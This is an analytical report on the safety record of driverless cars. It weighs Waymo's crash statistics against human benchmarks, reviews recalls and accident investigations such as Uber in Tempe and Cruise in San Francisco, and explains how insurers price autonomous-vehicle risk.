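| Rider-only miles | Data to | Serious injury or death | Airbag in any vehicle | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | September 2025 | about 90% fewer | about 80% fewer | about 80% fewer |
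| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220.6 million | March 2026 | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The injury figure has stayed nearly the same while the mileage grew 38-fold, the software changed many times and the fleet entered new cities. A result due to luck or to one good software version would probably have varied more.

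### How the human benchmark works

The human benchmark is an estimate of how often average drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. Quartz says the comparison is with people driving "identical routes", but the data do not support a match that close.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required since 2021. Companies have had to report even trivial contact, and in 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The data on human drivers come from police records, and Waymo cites NHTSA's estimate that drivers do not report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. A simple count of reports would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is, so the company compares only crashes with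 an injury, a serious injury or a deployed airbag.

For injury crashes, Waymo also multiplies the human rate by about 1.47 (1/0.68) to allow for the 32% that go unreported. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the corrected benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo applies no correction to serious-injury or airbag crashes, although it thinks human drivers probably under-report those too. If so, those two comparisons understate its advantage.

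The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it by where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a quiet district and 6 in a busy one. If residents do 80% of their driving in the quiet district, their average is 2.8. A taxi service that does 75% of its driving in the busy district should be compared with a benchmark of 5. If the service had one crash per million miles, its rate would be 64% below the residents' average and 80% below the weighted benchmark. Late-night driving is more dangerous, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

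Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Collisions involving Waymo's fleet usually include only one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the rate per driver. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. An average fleet would therefore look about 75% worse than average if its crashed-vehicle rate were compared with the crash rate.

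Both sides of the comparison also include crashes regardless of fault. If another driver hits a Waymo car waiting at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo. This avoids arguments about blame and captures crashes in which the Waymo car's odd driving provoked the other driver's mistake. However, the totals therefore measure how often people get hurt around these cars, not how well the cars drive. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 183.

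Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes differs between cities mostly because the human benchmark differs. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, although its own rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

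### Three serious crashes

A reduction of more than 90% is less precise than it looks because it depends on very few events. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles, or 47 fewer. If 47 is 94% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes and Waymo had 3. Waymo's city figures for the same period imply the same total, with two crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

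With so few crashes, luck matters. Let $\lambda$ be the number that a fleet like this would have on average over the same distance. The highest plausible value is the one at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2} + \frac{\lambda^3}{6}\right) = 0.025$$

This gives $\lambda \approx 8.8$. The lowest plausible value, at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, is about 0.6. Dividing both values by 50 puts Waymo's rate at about 1% to 18% of the benchmark, a reduction of about 82% to 99%. This range assumes the benchmark is exact.

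The June 2026 figures, a 95% reduction and 55 fewer serious crashes, imply 58 expected crashes and still only 3 actual ones. The range narrows slightly, to between 85% and 99%. The reduction rose from 94% to 95% because the fleet drove farther without another serious crash. Even if the fleet's safety had not changed, there was about an even chance of no serious crash in the extra 51 million miles, so the rise is not evidence that the cars improved.

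The count could also change as Waymo obtains more police reports. Waymo includes a crash only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it lists a case as "unknown" until it has the report. If two unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 91%.

The injury total is much more certain. The June figures imply about 183 Waymo crashes against 1,024 expected, a reduction of about 82%, with a range of 79% to 85% from chance alone. The main doubt is the benchmark, which would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to be no safer than average. The largest known adjustment, the correction for unreported crashes, changes the benchmark by a factor of 1.47.

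### Independent checks

For years almost every comparison came from Waymo. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Henry Liu, who leads the Mcity test centre, as saying that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo disputed this. On its website it publishes a file of every crash it counted, with the federal report number, along with its mileage by location and the human crash counts behind the benchmark. The journalist Timothy Lee, whose team checks Waymo's crash reports, told The Argument that he could think of nothing obvious missing from the crash data. He would also have preferred outsiders to do the comparison, but said nobody had taken it on.

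*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) presents a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Waymo's researchers had adjusted the human crash data upwards. IIHS left those data unchanged and instead counted only the company-reported crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that about 22% qualified, including 64 involving Waymo cars with no driver.

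*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo vehicles had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be between about 59% and 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The method probably overstates Waymo's relative crash rate slightly, because it counts crashes that a reasonable person would report, and many people do not report such crashes. But it relies on the researchers' judgement, and they concede that reading every account by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

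The IIHS study also found that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often. The second figure is evidence against the common suspicion that driverless cars are safe only because they brake abruptly and let other people hit them.

The two studies' results for individual cities are harder to reconcile. IIHS found crash rates 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the mileage was small, the rate was 4% higher. By contrast, San Francisco is one of Waymo's best cities in the company's own figures. The studies cover different years and types of crash, so both may be right. San Francisco officials should still be wary of the 90% figure, because it covers only injury crashes and depends on an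 unusually high human benchmark.

Jang compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, without using mileage. A language model sorted the companies' crash accounts into the categories used in police data, and Jang compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, by all operators, with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The result for turning crashes is weaker because the federal data do not allow a direct check of how well the model recognised them. Shares also don't measure totals, since a fleet could have few turning crashes and many of every other kind. However, the pattern matches the crash types in which Waymo reports its largest reductions.

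Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. This is useful evidence about the causes, but companies write the crash accounts themselves, and Jang found that their wording can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model given the company's account reached the same result in only 7.

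All of these checks depend on Waymo's crash reports, and the rate comparisons also depend on the mileage it publishes. NHTSA can take action against a company that misreports crashes, but no law requires Waymo to publish its mileage.

### Empty cars, new software and easy roads

Driverless cars can crash with nobody inside to injure, and Zipper cites an estimate that Waymo's cars in California are empty for around half their miles. Jang found that somebody was hurt in 44% of the more severe crashes when a driverless car had passengers and in 14% when it was empty. The figure for human drivers was 66%. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human-driven cars.

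Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82%. It also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car is occupied. This is convincing evidence of a reduction, but a city may care about harm per mile of useful travel. If the cars are empty for half their miles, the crash rate per mile with a passenger is twice the rate per mile driven, and the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 64%.

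Software updates are a harder problem. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since each version has its own failure rate. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent, that researchers routinely pool data on different manufacturers' emergency braking systems, and that every release must pass an internal review.

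Subtracting the March totals from the June ones leaves about 27 injury crashes in 51 million miles, where average drivers would have had at least 160. The most recent quarter was therefore at least as good as the full record. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet has about 2.7 injury crashes a week. An update that made it as dangerous as human drivers would raise that to about 15, which the company would notice within days. An update that only doubled the rate might take a month to stand out, and by then most of the cars could have been running it for weeks. The pooled total shows that past updates did no lasting harm on average, but it does not guarantee that the next one will be safe.

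The crash rates also reflect the work of remote staff, who advise a car when it meets something confusing. An operator who bought the cars and ran them with fewer staff could therefore not assume the same rates. Missy Cummings, who directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that companies should disclose how much these staff contribute. Waymo cites an outside audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that its remote assistance followed industry best practice, but that finding does not show how often the cars needed help.

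Waymo's cars have also done most of their driving on mapped city streets, often with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Liu told Zipper that comparing this with ordinary human driving was unfair. The Argument counters that the benchmark is already limited to similar streets, and that those in San Francisco are more dangerous than the national average. That makes the comparison fair for those streets, but it doesn't show how the cars would compare with human drivers elsewhere. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the benchmark leaves out interstates and freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's record also includes no appreciable driving in snow.

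Some critics accept the crash figures but object to the human benchmark. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard because the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo does compare its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver in simulated emergencies, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

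### Deaths

The record is least informative about deaths. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles but were not directly responsible for either. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars that included a stopped Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a different car then killed him. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, calculated a death rate per mile that was higher than the American average of one death per 80 million miles.

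The Argument points out that this comparison mixes deaths with vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Fatal crashes often involve several vehicles, so the average American vehicle is in one about every 56 million miles, a higher rate than deaths per mile driven. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about 2.3 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, and Waymo was in 2. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, compared with about 1.6 expected at the national rate.

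The corrected figures look better for Waymo, but with only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to three times it. RAND calculated that a test would need 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but its vehicles have been present at fatal crashes, so it does not meet that condition. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it has driven too few. Waymo also ran its own simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided every crash it was given when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

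A fleet with far fewer serious injuries will probably also have fewer deaths. This could be wrong if the software had a rare fault that killed people outright, because a handful of such crashes would hardly change the injury total.

### Tesla, Cruise and Zoox

IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that closed in 2024, and 10 by Zoox, which Amazon owns. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that researchers cannot compare companies without knowing their mileage. Human drivers in the study had about 4 such crashes per million miles. Zoox's rate would be 2.5 times that if it had driven 1 million miles, but a quarter of it if it had driven 10 million.

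*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made a rough comparison of Cruise and Waymo, using mileage the companies had given to California's regulators. It found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's did. The samples were small, about 750,000 miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo, but the difference is still a reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about robotaxis in general.

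The federal files can also mislead anyone who compares companies. Waymo lists the operator of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise put "remote". Jang found that a search for "none" between 2021 and 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other, and leaves out 120 driverless crashes by Waymo's competitors. Treating every tow as a sign of severe damage would also make driverless crashes look worse than they were. The files contain 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did, largely because companies collect any car that can't resume driving itself.

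Tesla's best-known safety figures, which give miles per crash with its driver-assistance software switched on, are not comparable with Waymo's. A person supervises Tesla's software and takes over when it makes a mistake, so the figures measure the two together. Drivers also choose when to switch it on. If they use it mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, comparing it with all human driving would make it look safer than it is. None of this shows that Tesla's software is unsafe. When Zipper asked IIHS about the driverless taxi services that Tesla and Zoox run, a spokesman said there was not enough data to draw any conclusions.

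Miles per crash is also a poor way to compare systems. Waymo gives an example, taken from a checklist of research practice, in which one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

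### From an average to a particular situation

There is strong evidence that, on surface streets in these cities, this fleet, with its maps and remote staff, has injured people far less often per mile than average drivers. An insurer covering the same service in Phoenix next quarter can use that finding almost directly. Results from Atlanta give some support for extending it to a new city, since injury crashes there were 87% below the benchmark over the first 8.6 million miles. The absence of serious crashes in Atlanta is weaker evidence, because average drivers would have had only about two, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have had none about 15% of the time.

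The same total is poor evidence about any particular situation. Suppose that in some unusual road layout human drivers would have had 2 injury crashes over the whole record, and Waymo's cars had 20. Waymo's cars would be ten times as dangerous as human drivers there, but the 18 extra crashes would lower the overall reduction only from 84% to 82%.

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025, for example, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Rare situations are even harder to assess from crash rates. If the cars meet a certain kind of flooded underpass once in 10 million miles, they have met it about 27 times. Even if none of those encounters led to a crash, the chance of a crash the next time could be as high as one in ten.

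## Recalls and accident investigations: what unexpected behaviour looks like

The school-bus recall was the first of five that Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026. The behaviour behind them hardly affected the company's crash rates, because it usually didn't lead to a crash. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

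An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, which publishes the manufacturer's own account. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them remotely, so it has sometimes finished the repair long before it files. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and dates from May 2025, but the faulty software predated a November 2024 release.

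The table lists the five later recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) describe the two from November 2026.

| Filed | What the cars did | First event listed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | 3,067 | Software update |
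| 6 May 2026 | Drove into a flooded road | 20 April 2026 | 3,791 | No driving where floods are likely |
| 17 June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 3,871 | Software update |
| 19 November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving |
| 19 November 2026 | Moved off against a police officer's signal | 8 May 2026 | 4,488 | Software update |

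### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had finished its stop.

Two parts of the software combined to cause this. One, which had been there for some time, keeps the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. The other predicts what other road users will do, and Waymo changed it in a release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the school bus, so the car drove on to clear the way.

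A simplified planner shows how this can happen. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 10 to passing a stopped school bus and 50 to blocking a priority vehicle, including the bus. The car stays put as long as the estimated chance that it is blocking the bus is below 20%, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. An update that raises the estimate from 10% to 30% makes the car pass the bus, even though the school bus rule is unchanged. Engineers who tested only the new software's predictions would probably miss this change in behaviour.

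Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September and then drove on. The company later judged this to be the first known case. The public found out from an Atlanta television station, which broadcast video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* also dates that incident to 22 September, so the two may be the same. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it noted that the car had passed close to children getting off. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

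Austin's school district documented 19 other incidents, including one in which the car drove on while a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed an update that stops the car from prioritising clearing the way over waiting. By then, the fleet had driven roughly 14 to 18 million miles with the fault. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

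Waymo also pointed out that the car could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This is a weak defence, because a sensor cannot see a child hidden behind a large vehicle, and drivers have to wait for school buses because children can run out from behind them. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. No school bus was involved, and the NTSB (the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents) has yet to determine the cause.

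The update did not end the problem. The Robot Report notes that five of the 19 Austin cases came after Waymo assured the district that it had fixed the software, although some may have happened while the update was still reaching the fleet. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency found that most of the violations happened after Waymo said every car had the fix.

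Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can only cite violations that are detected. A count of encounters with stopped school buses would be better evidence. By the $3/r$ rule, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail in fewer than one encounter in a thousand.

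### A flooded road

The flood recall is based on a single event. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the event in San Antonio. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The perception software therefore worked. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but in deep water the car can lose control.

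Waymo restricted the fleet the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall. NHTSA replied that the report did not include the remedy and asked for an amended report.

Such a restriction works only if the operator can predict where the water will be. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Either the restriction missed some floods or the problem also occurred on slower roads.

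### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. Its construction-zone recall describes two ways its cars drove into roadworks. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to give the fleet better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane.

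In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two possible reasons why its cars drove into construction zones. The software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car may enter a closed lane to avoid a merging lorry. The filing mentions no collisions or injuries, but one passenger told CBS News that his car had sped up among construction signs and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Police chased the car until it left the freeway.

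Waymo suspended freeway driving again. In the version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June, it promised unspecified software improvements. In the amended version of 2 July, it explained that the new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher among hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Remote staff can also do more to help a car that has entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update.

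The cars kept entering closed lanes, and Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were creating a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. It drove briefly on the shoulder until the police blocked that too.

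On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing. The DMV pointed out that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. It will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

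Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed the recall for closed freeway lanes and reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of the month its cars were still off the freeways while it worked on a permanent fix.

### An officer's hand signal

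The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it halted at the line. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car drove forward and collided with another car that came out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would have assumed the officer was still there and still wanted them to wait.

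Waymo had already reported what is very probably the same crash. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account of a collision in Austin that May, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The car stopped and, "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection", where it collided with a car that an officer had waved through. The account leaves out that an officer had told the Waymo car to stop, so anyone using these accounts to study the causes of crashes would have missed the most important fact. It was a first report, due within five days, and Waymo may not have understood the cause yet.

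The crash would also have been missing from Waymo's main comparisons with human drivers. Both cars needed towing, but nobody reported an injury and no airbag deployed, so it fits none of the three categories Waymo compares. Waymo sent out the software update between mid-September and 6 November, so the first cars received it about four months after the crash.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Waymo's filings explain a failure in a paragraph or two. An accident investigation can go into much more detail because investigators can examine the vehicle's logs. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. After watching the car's video, the city's police chief said the crash would have been hard to avoid whether a person or a computer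 was driving. In its 2019 report, the NTSB used the car's logs to give a different account.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The lidar detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 | The software changes the class to vehicle, still stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | The class alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
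| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The class changes back to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The class changes back to bicycle, now fully in the car's lane, and it is too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | The car begins to slow and sounds an alert |
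| 0.02 | The safety operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions, and without them it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian.

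From 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, the software deliberately delayed braking. Uber's engineers had added this one-second delay before any emergency braking because of false alarms, to give the software time to check the danger and the operator time to act. The car was travelling at about 43 mph and was some 23 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had braked immediately at 6 m/s², it would have hit her at about 22 mph instead of 39 mph.

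Uber told the NTSB that it had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to prevent erratic behaviour, and that it relied on the operator to intervene. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The operator was looking at her phone for much of the trip, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and weak assessment of the risks. This was fair, since Uber had made the operator the only real safeguard against a fault it knew about.

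### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after some kinds of collision and to stay where it was after others. The software classified this collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. A consultancy that examined the data for Cruise found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. Pulling over is good behaviour after a minor collision, but nobody had made sure that the car would first check whether anyone was underneath it.

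Cruise's managers knew about the dragging by the next day, when staff met regulators. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, employees planned to show a video of the crash without describing it. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the playback, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and also paid $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report.

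Cruise recalled 950 cars. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven only a few million driverless miles, so its crash record was too short to reveal a fault this rare in advance.

### Competing goals and lost information

In most of these cases, the software was pursuing a reasonable goal at the wrong time. Keeping out of a bus's way, avoiding a merging lorry, clearing the road after a crash and not braking for false alarms are all things a good driver does. Waymo dealt with the bus problem by ranking one goal above another. This works for conflicts that engineers know about, but a planner with 20 goals has 190 pairs that might conflict, and the right ranking may depend on the situation. For example, if an ambulance came up behind a car waiting for a school bus, the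 car might have to edge forward.

A controller can also lose information that it still needs. The Uber software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and Waymo's car moved off after the officer disappeared from view. The false sensor readings on the Boeing 777 near Perth had a similar cause, because a restart had erased the record of a fault. Storing information for longer creates another problem. A car that waits indefinitely for an officer who has left will block the intersection, so engineers have to choose when an instruction expires and test that choice.

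Some of the conditions were rare, but the failures came in clusters. Waymo's two freeway recalls list 24 events, of which 15 happened on three days. Identical cars made the same mistake at the same closure. Test mileage calculations assume that failures are independent, which is false for a fleet like this.

The clusters also make it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. If Waymo's cars meet a confusing closure only every few weeks, a month without incidents after an update may just mean that they have not met one. The school-bus and construction-zone updates both seemed to work well enough for Waymo to keep or resume the service, but the behaviour came back. Before accepting that a fault is fixed, a procurer should ask the supplier to recreate the original situations and test the new software on them and on variations, which also mattered in the case of the retrained KataGo.

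Restricting the ODD is a much quicker remedy, because the operator doesn't have to understand the fault. Keeping cars off freeways, for example, prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes. But the buyer gets a smaller service than it paid for, and the operator can only exclude conditions it can recognise in advance. It can exclude freeways, but nobody can list in advance every intersection where a police officer will be directing traffic. According to Waymo's report on the Austin crash, the car was within its ODD at the time.

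### The limits of case reports

Case reports give little evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. The 19 passes in Austin would be alarming if the cars had met 100 stopped school buses and much less so if they had met 20,000, but neither the district nor Waymo's filing gives the number of encounters. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing doesn't include those figures.

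The cases that become public are also only a selection of what happens. Television footage and a school district's records revealed the school-bus problem, and frightened passengers and police officers can report what a car does in a construction zone, but there is no such witness when a car misjudges a gap on an empty street at night. The selection can also make driverless cars look worse, because people notice and film a Waymo car doing something they would ignore in an ordinary driver. Companies also decide what to put in their reports, as the regulators who met Cruise discovered. After the first school-bus reports, NHTSA looked beyond the cases already public. It told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it would look for similar incidents, and NPR reports that the agency gave the company until 20 January 2026 to document them.

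The explanations also describe only how the software behaved. Waymo's reports on school buses, floods and construction zones all leave the field for the cause of the defect blank. Elsewhere in the school-bus report, a description of what went wrong says the software "reasoned that it should proceed". The description identifies which parts of the software interacted, but not why the new prediction model treated a stationary car as an obstacle to a stationary bus. It also does not establish whether the model makes the same mistake with, say, a tram, so an engineer outside the company could not use the report to predict the next failure.

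## What insurers' claims data, prices and exclusions show

An insurer that covers a fleet of driverless cars has to estimate how often the cars will cause a loss and how much each loss will cost, figures that recall reports don't include. The insurer loses money if its estimates are wrong, so a low premium can be independent evidence that the cars are safe. The strength of that evidence depends on where the insurer's figures come from and what the policy excludes.

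### Setting a price from past claims

For ordinary cars, an insurer multiplies the expected number of claims by the average cost of a claim, then adds its expenses, a margin for uncertainty and a profit. If a group of drivers makes 3 property-damage claims per million miles and the average claim costs $5,000, the claims cost 1.5 cents a mile. This works well because millions of similar drivers have made claims, people's driving changes slowly, and one driver's crash doesn't make another's more likely. The method is less reliable for a new learned controller, which has a short record and whose behaviour can change overnight with an update. Every car in the fleet may also run the same software, so one fault could cause crashes in many of them.

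Actuaries handle a short record by giving it partial weight, which they call its credibility, $Z$:

$$\text{expected rate} = Z \times \text{own rate} + (1 - Z) \times \text{benchmark rate}$$

The standard rule starts with the number of claims that would justify relying on the fleet's own record alone. Actuaries find it in the same way that Feng and colleagues worked out how many simulated crashes they needed, again at 90% confidence, but they allow an error of 5% instead of 30%:

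$$n = \left(\frac{1.645}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}082$$

If a fleet has fewer than 1,082 claims, the rule reduces the weight on its record until the record adds an error of only 5% to the estimate. For $n$ claims, this weight is $Z = \sqrt{n/1082}$. A fleet with 10 claims gets a weight of about 10%, and the benchmark gets the other 90%.

### The Swiss Re and Waymo study

The best-known claims evidence comes from a 2024 report by Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), the report found that other people made nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

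Swiss Re compared Waymo's claims record with those of two groups of human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population, adjusted to the zip codes where Waymo operates. Against drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The second comparison is useful because newer cars could have explained part of Waymo's advantage over the whole population.

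Going by the percentages, average drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 bodily-injury claims. There were only nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, so chance alone leaves a range of about 77% to 95% for the property-damage reduction and 71% to 99% for bodily injury.

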